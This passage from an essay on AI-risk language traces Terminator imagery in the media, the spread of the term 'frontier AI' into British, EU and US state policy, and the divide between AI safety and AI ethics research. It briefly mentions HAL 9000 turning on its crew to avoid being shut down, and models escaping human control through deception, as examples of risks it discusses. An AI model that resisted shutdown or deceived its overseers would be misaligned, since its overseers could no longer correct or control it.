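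Piper's worry about ridicule is also plausible, but neither experiment tests it. Bingaman and colleagues asked whether people supported AI, and someone who laughs at the Terminator could give the same answer as someone who has never thought about it. In reply to Piper, skluug argues that people find the film silly largely *because* it shows AI wiping out humanity, so they'll find the serious version silly too. That is a good reason not to expect much from denying the resemblance, but it doesn't show that embracing the resemblance would work.

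The comparison also draws attention to weapons. Watts's *The Terminator at 40*, published in October 2024 for the film's anniversary, argues that the film still influences how people see the threat of AI. The version in Stuff recounts that the American general Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the legal and ethical problems of weapons that choose their own targets. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that such talk among defence officials may hide duller uses of AI, such as sorting data and supporting decisions, that will affect wars sooner. But the film fits some military questions quite well. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* discusses the danger that AI will leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis, a scenario close to Skynet's war.

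Even the Terminator doesn't have a fixed meaning. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) points out that the robot in the second film protects people, obeys them and uses force with superhuman precision. American statements at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have promised much the same qualities. Bode and colleagues warn against assuming that audiences understand such stories as scholars do, and note that few researchers have checked whether they do.

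### A film from 1984

*The Terminator* came out sixteen years before Yudkowsky founded his institute and eighteen before Bostrom defined existential risk. Early advocates did not choose the film's imagery, whatever influence it has had. Their audience already had a picture of dangerous AI, so they had to begin by saying what they did not mean. The film affected how people heard the later argument, as well as adding one more voice to the total. The simple urn of speakers leaves out this first effect, which is one way order could matter.

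The film's success was partly luck. Cameron wrote the script in a shabby hotel in Rome in 1982, after losing his first directing job, on *Piranha II*. According to Adom Online's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, the producer could raise only $6.4 million, and Cameron expected two bigger science-fiction films to easily outsell it in the autumn of 1984. The film earned $78.4 million.

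One of those rivals was *2010*, the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If that had become the film everyone remembered, editors might now illustrate AI risk with the red lens of HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001*. HAL has no humanoid body and fights no war. It turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it treats that as a threat to the mission. This is very close to the researchers' argument and illustrates it much better than a metal skeleton does.

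The general idea of machines turning on people did not depend on Cameron. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) traces the film to HAL, whose red eye the cyborg shares, and to fears about computers that had been growing since the 1970s. Humanoid machines were older still, and a different hit film might have provided a different robot. Some picture of rebellious machines was therefore probably unavoidable, though it could easily have been something other than the Terminator's skeleton.

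The picture persists because readers recognise it instantly, picture agencies stock it, and even its critics reproduce it. Matthews put the Terminator in a headline to reject the image. A Stanford University web page introducing the *Bulletin*'s article on misleading science fiction carries a Getty Images photograph of a Terminator.

Still, the German figures are evidence against lock-in. Better Images of AI, a London nonprofit, commissions alternative pictures and gives them away, but it is unclear whether many editors switched because the pictures were free. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ordinary contact with ChatGPT changed journalists' idea of what AI looks like, from an autonomous robot to a program on a screen. By 2023, ChatGPT was tied with computer chips as the most common computer image in their sample.

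## "Frontier AI"

In 2023, governments needed a name for the new AI systems. "Foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "advanced AI" were all available. Britain chose "frontier AI", and by the end of 2025 California and New York had written "frontier" into their laws. The change was quick and well documented, so the spread of the term is easier to trace than that of "doom" or the Terminator.

### From praise to warning

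The linguist Brigitte Nerlich traced the phrase in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). She started with the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective "frontier" as at the cutting edge of research or technology. Its 1955 example, from an American military journal, places guided missiles at "the frontier of our technology". The writer was admiring the research, even though missiles are dangerous. A 2018 example from Twitter lists AI with blockchain and biometrics as "frontier technologies" that could help with health and development.

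Nerlich then searched news reports from 2006 onwards and found the phrase "frontier AI" from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine credited China with leading "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic articles she found, from 2019, were by Chinese researchers writing about medicine and finance. The finance article listed expert systems, a technique fashionable in the 1980s, among its frontier technologies. These writers were all describing research and technology in general, not a class of dangerous models.

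On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The dangerous abilities might include helping an amateur make a new biological weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, or escaping human control by deception. The word "could" was important because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before anyone knew what a new model was able to do. They thought that no general model had such abilities yet, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

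Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and for sharing information with governments. The founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023) defines frontier models as large machine-learning models that can handle many kinds of task and are more capable than "the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger, although the Forum's purpose was safety. Taken literally, it also excludes every existing model, because none can be more capable than the most advanced of them. The term was still so new that *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a commentary on the launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, warned that it was not necessarily widely accepted.

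The British government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that officials said reflected its focus. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose abilities might be enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". Their full definition was almost certainly copied from a blog post that Anderljung and two co-authors had published on 10 July, which it matches word for word. Sara Hooker, another co-author of the July paper, is one of the eight expert reviewers listed in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit that autumn.

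The definition seems to have reached Washington too, but without the word "frontier". In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on what it called "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the order's definition, which includes three of the four dangers in the July paper and omits only disinformation. The July paper describes models evading control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". One text probably drew on the other, or both on a common source.

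### Who coined it?

On 16 October 2023 the British government announced the agenda for the first day of its summit, on "the risks of Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part, replied on Twitter that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He added that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked for his source. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and he understood that the phrase was older.

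The 2018 uses show that Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the phrase, but not who first used it for a class of AI models, because databases of news and journal articles don't record what people say inside companies.

Stilgoe has a better case about the definition. Four of the July paper's 24 authors, including two of the six lead authors, listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on the paper while a contractor for the company. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. Four more authors were from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab, so nine of the 24 had ties to companies that build AI. The rest were mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes.

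Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided the alternative term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used it, and using it again would cause confusion. This is a small example of what Page calls crowding out. If EU lawmakers had picked another term first, the British taskforce might have had a different name.

### Most advanced or most dangerous?

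Nerlich compares "frontier AI" to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because it can mean pioneering or potentially catastrophic. The July paper uses the term in the catastrophic sense, while the Forum uses it to mean pioneering. By the time of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments and companies had moved towards a corrected version of the Forum's definition, which covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts the same wording.

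The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese project that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to lead, gives a third definition. It covers models at the frontier of capability in general *or specialised* domains, and the agents and robots built on them. The table applies the three definitions to four cases.

| | Seoul, 2024 | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | World Internet Conference, 2026 |
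|---|---|---|---|
| The best general model, before safety tests | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Yes |
| The same model, if tests could rule out severe dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| An overtaken general model that can help an amateur make a weapon | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A narrow model that is the best at designing toxic molecules | No | No | Yes |

A model that newer ones have overtaken is the most troublesome case. Suppose a model was the best available in January, and developers released four better ones by December. It can help with a weapon as much as it could in January, but it is cheaper to run and many more people may have copies. A ministry that takes "frontier" to mean "newest" would stop watching the model at about the time it became easy to get. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written before the Bletchley summit,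 made this point and noted that the July paper's definition would still cover such a model.

Defining the frontier by danger means that somebody has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues admit that this may be difficult, and some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. They also call frontier AI a "dynamic category", since a model could leave it if society's defences improved.

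*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also suggests treating the frontier as the edge of what regulators understand. American chemicals law works similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country and treats anything not on it as "new". A model would stop being "frontier" once regulators knew its abilities and risks well. This definition may be closest to the everyday sense of the word, but a model that everyone knew to be dangerous would need a separate rule.

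LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni use the term "strategic polysemy" for the use of AI terms with a technical and an everyday meaning at once, in an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). "Frontier" is not among the abstract's examples, but it fits the description, since a company can use the word to praise a model in an advertisement and to warn about it in a safety report. There is less evidence that anyone planned this. The July paper sets out rival definitions and their drawbacks in an appendix, which someone trying to exploit the ambiguity would be unlikely to do.

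The ambiguity confuses people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, drew comments from readers who could not tell "frontier AI" from "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", although others liked having several terms. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, November 2026) still found no single agreed definition of "frontier AI".

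### Conquest, hype and industry

Some critics object to the metaphor itself. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) compares AI development to the settlement of the American West. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner used westward expansion to explain American democracy and self-reliance. Patricia Nelson Limerick and other historians later described the frontier as an excuse white settlers used to subjugate other people. Sanders and Schneier think AI could provide a similar "permission structure". Californian gold miners trespassed on public land, staked private claims to the minerals and exploited the water. They say AI companies train models on copyrighted work without settled legal grounds and hope to escape liability for what their products do. OpenAI paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process data that included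 graphic descriptions of violence and abuse.

The comparison reasonably describes some companies' conduct, but it doesn't show that the word "frontier" encourages it. Sanders and Schneier's examples include Uber and Airbnb, which ignored or got around local laws though nobody called them "frontier" companies. The people who gave "frontier AI" its official meaning wanted safety standards, compulsory reporting and perhaps licences, which is close to the opposite of a lawless West. The word's associations also depend on the audience. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mentions one person who thought of colonialism, but notes that "frontier" has been used successfully in Washington, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to a recent science bill, the Endless Frontier Act.

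Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether. Ravindran and colleagues summarise the argument as being that the term hypes something hypothetical and draws attention away from real harms. "Hypothetical" was a fair description in July 2023, when even the people defining the category knew of no general model dangerous enough to qualify. But the World Internet Conference has since divided the risks of frontier AI into five areas and named crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the three most pressing. All three already do considerable harm. The conference's report puts existential risk in a separate area, which it recommends assessing in advance because the possible triggers are poorly understood. An agenda about frontier AI can therefore prioritise present harms, even if the British one in 2023 mostly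 did not.

Stilgoe's complaint about industry is harder to answer. Confino (2023), reporting on the Forum's launch for Fortune in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…*, described the Forum as possibly the first real AI lobby. If policy is about whatever the most advanced companies are building, those companies know most about it, and ministers will want to consult them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that, under their own proposal, regulators who rely on the companies' expertise may end up favouring the industry, and licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them.

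The usual reply is that a narrow term would place no new duties on most people. A start-up that sells scheduling software, or a hospital that buys it, would be exempt because it does not build frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues hope that dealing with dangers in the underlying model would let smaller companies build on it with more confidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that so few firms work at the frontier that a government could supervise them without first hiring many officials, and that the rest of the industry would probably copy their practices.

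This is a good argument for a narrow category, but not for this particular name. It also does little to answer Stilgoe's objection, because the small size that makes a group easy to supervise also helps it lobby effectively. The argument assumes that advanced models will stay expensive to build. Anderljung and colleagues say that if millions of people could make them, governments might have to concentrate on how people use the models instead.

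### Europe's other word

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the same kind of system under the name "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". "General-purpose" describes what the model can do, and "systemic" describes how far the damage could spread. Unlike "frontier", neither word suggests exploration or a race.

The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is nearly the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The European Commission can also add models with an equivalent impact, and may consider how many people and businesses use them. Popularity is not part of the American or British definitions, and it makes more sense as a test for "systemic" risk than for being at a "frontier".

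The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, use different terms for the models they regulate, but both mainly cover testing, security and incidents. The EU Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Frontier developers must also publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

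The word "frontier" probably doesn't explain that difference. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also had "Frontier" in its title but would have gone much further, for instance by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in 2024 after a campaign by opponents who said it would stifle innovation. Its successor kept the word but imposed lighter duties, and Europe adopted broadly similar duties under another name.

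The term for the risk seems to matter more than the term for the model. In Europe, systemic risk includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. In California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A model that treated millions of people slightly unfairly could concern the European regulator but fall outside the Californian definition.

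### Into statute

The word "frontier" entered American law in stages. California's SB 1047 used it only in the title, and the bill's duties applied to "covered models". California's SB 53 made "frontier model" and "frontier developer" defined terms with legal consequences. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates the developers of "frontier models". Hochul presented it as building on California's law. This is the kind of self-reinforcement Pierson describes, since a second state gains from using the first state's terms, and companies would rather comply with one set of definitions than two.

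*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and related ideas, explains that the choice of term matters in law because courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind. If a law used "frontier AI" without defining it, a judge might well take it to mean only the newest models and exclude any that had been overtaken. California and New York largely avoided this problem by defining the term. But a definition can also become outdated, and the review warns that putting the wrong one in legislation can make a law ineffective or even counterproductive.

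To remove the word "frontier" from Californian law, both houses of the legislature would have to pass an amendment and the governor would have to sign it. New York would need to do the same, or the two states' terms would no longer match. An agency could not make the change alone, because a regulation can generally clarify a definition in a statute but not override it. Companies would then have to revise the documents they publish under these laws. All of this would be easier than replacing a railway, but a legislator would have to spend time on it and would gain very little.

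Outside the law, switching terms is much easier. A minister can simply start saying "advanced AI", which *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommended as the default in 2023 because it is neutral and free of jargon. But few people seem motivated enough to switch. The World Internet Conference plans to publish a report on "frontier AI" every year. Ravindran and colleagues think India should not imitate the race to build the largest models. They recount Helfrich's case against the word "frontier" but then adopt it themselves, arguing that the frontier of AI can also be the smallest model that does the job.

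California lawmakers could also keep the word "frontier" in state law for decades while changing which models it covers. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating.

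## The division between existential risk and present harms

California's SB 53 requires plans for catastrophes but not for everyday unfairness. When the law passed, researchers had been arguing for about a decade over which deserved more attention. They had also renamed the two sides at least twice, and each pair of names framed the argument differently.

### Presentists and futurists

In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that fear of an "existential threat" from AI was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples were sexism and racism in software that judges people at work, at home and in court. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the article as typical of the "presentist" faction, which wants attention to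 go to existing and near-term AI rather than, as the "futurist" faction wants, to AI that might one day transform the world.

By this account, the split began long before Bostrom's book. Early researchers such as Good thought machines would soon think as well as people. When that didn't happen, most of the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and many researchers avoided more ambitious work because they feared for their respectability. These first presentists were engineers with practical aims. Baum's label "presentist" also groups Crawford with Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". It therefore covers both people who want to get on with building AI and people who think the results are causing harm, who may agree on little besides their focus on present AI.

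The futurists were also a mixed group. Some hoped to build a machine with general intelligence because it would be a great intellectual achievement. Others shared Bostrom's concern for future generations, which Baum traces to the principle that every life counts equally. Baum notes the irony that people also oppose racial bias because they believe in equality, so the same principle can lead to opposite priorities.

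### Near-term and long-term

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed to bridge "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI, which they associated with "two seemingly separate communities". Prunkl and Whittlestone objected in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people were using these terms to distinguish four things at once: how advanced the AI is, how soon it affects society, how certain the effect is, and how extreme it would be. Some writers defined near-term problems by timing, as those society already faces, but long-term problems by capability, as those that need much more advanced AI.

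People can easily confuse when a capability arrives with when its effects arrive, because both involve time. The table separates the two, with an invented example in each cell.

| | Effects come soon | Effects come much later, or last very long |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | A biased program refuses someone a loan | Decades of biased decisions create an inequality that no later government can undo |
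| Much more advanced systems | A new system takes over most office work within months of its release | A system that nobody can control shapes civilization for centuries |

"Near-term" brings to mind the top left cell and "long-term" the bottom right, so people tend to forget the other two. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of current systems, and did much of their work on them. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which ordinary AI harms slowly weaken society, also arises from these lasting effects.

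The confusion also led people to argue about different questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon, and argued that it was therefore no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem so early.

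The term "long-term" implied that the danger was far away, as many of the people worried about it believed at the time. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites a respected 2020 forecast whose median date for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2024 many estimates put it less than ten years away, and Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards the safety side, proposed abandoning the term. It also fits poorly with Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate, which concerned extinction within a decade.

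The essay *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) points out that the term "near-term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, though discrimination will be around for a long time. The essay also objects to the labels "ethics" and "safety". Some of the best-known moral philosophers who write about AI are concerned mainly with the far future, and a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is a safety problem for the person arrested.

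These names stuck anyway. Häggström recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but that he had since learned the two communities "despise each other".

### Counting the division

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic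 bias", as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then scored each author based on all of that author's papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two people on the same side.

AI safety and AI ethics authors collaborate within their own side well above the rate expected by chance. If they had chosen partners without regard to side, only about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one. The reported figures are 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, which imply that for every 100 collaborations across the divide there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors.

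Of the 591 collaborations counted, 277 were within one side, 214 were within the other, and 100 were between the two. The 491 within a single side make up the 83.1 percent in the headline figure. These counts leave no room for mixed authors, who were 51 percent of those with two or more papers. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to the nearer side, so the headline figure doesn't reflect the people who write about both subjects.

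The method itself also produces some of the separation. When two people write a paper together, its vocabulary counts towards both their scores, which makes them look more alike. Specialists in most subjects also work mainly with each other, so we would need the same figure for other neighbouring fields, such as machine translation and speech recognition, to know whether 83 percent is unusual.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the links between the sides depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 88.1 percent of the chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. (The abstract gives this as 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore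 arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, and it would exist wherever one drew the line between the fields.

Similarly, chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9 percent of pairs of researchers with one on each side. That is less than the 21.5 percent expected if labels were assigned at random, but more than the 15.0 percent for pairs within ethics.

The study provides good evidence that the communities are partly separate, but little about why. It can't show whether vocabulary divided them, because it sorted the papers by vocabulary and its records begin four years after Crawford's article.

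In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted papers by origin, taking 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used a language model to classify how far each paper engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4 percent as "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description seems harsh for a paper about, say, noisy data, whose authors may have had no reason to mention the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's whole approach, and 26 of those were ethics papers.

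The contempt that Aaronson described therefore hardly appears in the research itself. Most papers on each side don't mention the other side's work, even where both study the same thing. Researchers in both fields work on systems that nobody can interpret, and both groups complain about benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to.

### The distraction argument

In public, the two sides have mostly argued over whether attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. The complaint that it does became common after the open letters of spring 2023, but experts had made it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the vivid scenarios in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk.

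The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Existential risk has gained a larger amount of them.
3. As a result, present harms have received less than they otherwise would have.
4. That loss has hurt people.

Ministers have limited time, and the Bletchley summit shows that existential risk gained attention. But total attention to AI can grow, as Häggström points out. News about extinction might draw readers away from stories about bias, or it might interest them in AI's effects generally, including bias.

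Suppose that a newspaper publishes 100 stories a month on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. After a burst of alarm about extinction, it publishes 200, of which 60 are about extinction. Stories about present harms have risen from 80 to 140, but their share has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. Each side can quote a correct figure, but neither figure shows whether the alarm reduced coverage of present harms. Without the alarm, ChatGPT alone might have led the newspaper to publish 160 stories about present harms, in which case the alarm reduced that coverage by 20 stories.

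*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more specific version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk fuels hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and legislators to discuss future AI instead of present AI. The paper finds little support for any of these claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings of extinction do. Executives already had money and influence. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

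Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not from a neutral party. Its arguments are stronger evidence that critics have not proved their case than that the case is false. The veto, for instance, means that the people worried about catastrophe lost, but they may still have taken up months of legislators' time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely, for example when a developer has to choose between cleaning biased data and doing work that would reduce the risk of loss of control.

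The premise that the loss has hurt people is the least studied. Supporting it would require finding a rule against discrimination that failed, or an investigation that lost its funding, *because* officials or donors had turned to existential risk.

### Headlines, grants and conference papers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how different framings of AI affect ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants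 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The numbers in brackets are p-values, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as good evidence that an effect isn't due to chance. A dash means the article reports no result.

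| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again in the third and largest experiment and didn't find it. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Häggström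 mentions a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

These experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines stop readers caring about bias. But the participants rated each danger separately and could say they were very worried about all of them, whereas an editor has to choose which dangers to put on the front page. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article is therefore too strong. Its results concern the opinions of individual readers soon after they saw five headlines.

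Grunewald, whom both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues cite, compared institutions and public interest in the months before and after concern about extinction surged in spring 2023. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms mostly held steady or rose, and foundations continued to fund organisations that work on them. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, up from $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant.

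This rules out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms but not a smaller loss, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the same time, and foundations can take months to change direction.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers a longer period, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent throughout, but because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. At the general conferences on machine learning and language, where most AI researchers publish, ethics had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. Safety may therefore have crowded out some ethics work at those conferences, though not enough to shrink the field.

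Safety papers were rarely about extinction. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpreting models, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or controlling untrustworthy AI. Concern about catastrophe may have motivated many of the others, but their results are often useful against ordinary misbehaviour too.

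Nobody has measured how editors and legislators set their agendas. To do that, researchers would have to find out which stories an editor dropped to make room for one about extinction, or what a committee had planned to discuss before its members read the 2023 statement. The Bletchley summit, with its emphasis on frontier risks, is the critics' best single example. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it leaves open whether ministers would otherwise have spent two days on discrimination or not met at all.

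According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Its near-term concerns included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators who played down extinction risk did not necessarily adopt the AI ethics community's priorities.

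### Two arguments about what comes first

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue for focusing on present harms. Wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care already have victims. Hanna and Bender want policy to rest on research that outsiders can check, and object that OpenAI makes claims about what its models can do while keeping their training data secret. They regard extinction warnings from such companies as a tactic to keep regulators busy with imaginary problems.

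Silva adds an argument about whom people mean by "humanity". If a harm counts as catastrophic only when it would reach everyone, then harm that falls mainly on Black people can never qualify, however severe or long-lasting. This is a serious objection to using extinction as the measure of what matters, though it is not evidence that extinction is unlikely.

Part of Hanna and Bender's case now looks weaker. They compared language models to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and denied that the models could reason. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. But these advances don't help someone wrongly jailed because of AI, and a more capable surveillance system may do more damage than a poor one.

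In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replies to critics of this kind with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers had overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100.

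Price suggests the safety record of airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside therefore has to be extremely sure that it won't happen, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors, who told readers in June 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday, could not have been that sure.

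An obvious worry is that the rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough result. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, which is fair, since the median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 percent. The rule is a good argument against dismissing extinction, but it gives no guidance on how many people should work on preventing it or what they should leave undone. Price would like a single community to deal with both kinds of danger.

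### What divided the communities

Baum describes a similar split among nanotechnology researchers, which the terms of the AI debate can hardly have caused. Most researchers wanted attention and money to go to existing and near-term work instead of the transformative machines that a minority expected later. This suggests that the division over AI would have arisen whatever terms people used.

The two AI communities also differed in training and manners. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, the ethics side grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. The safety side has older roots in control theory, but many of its members now come from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose supporters try to reason carefully about how to do the most good. Some safety researchers went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked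 people why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such bluntness was probably normal in their own community, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

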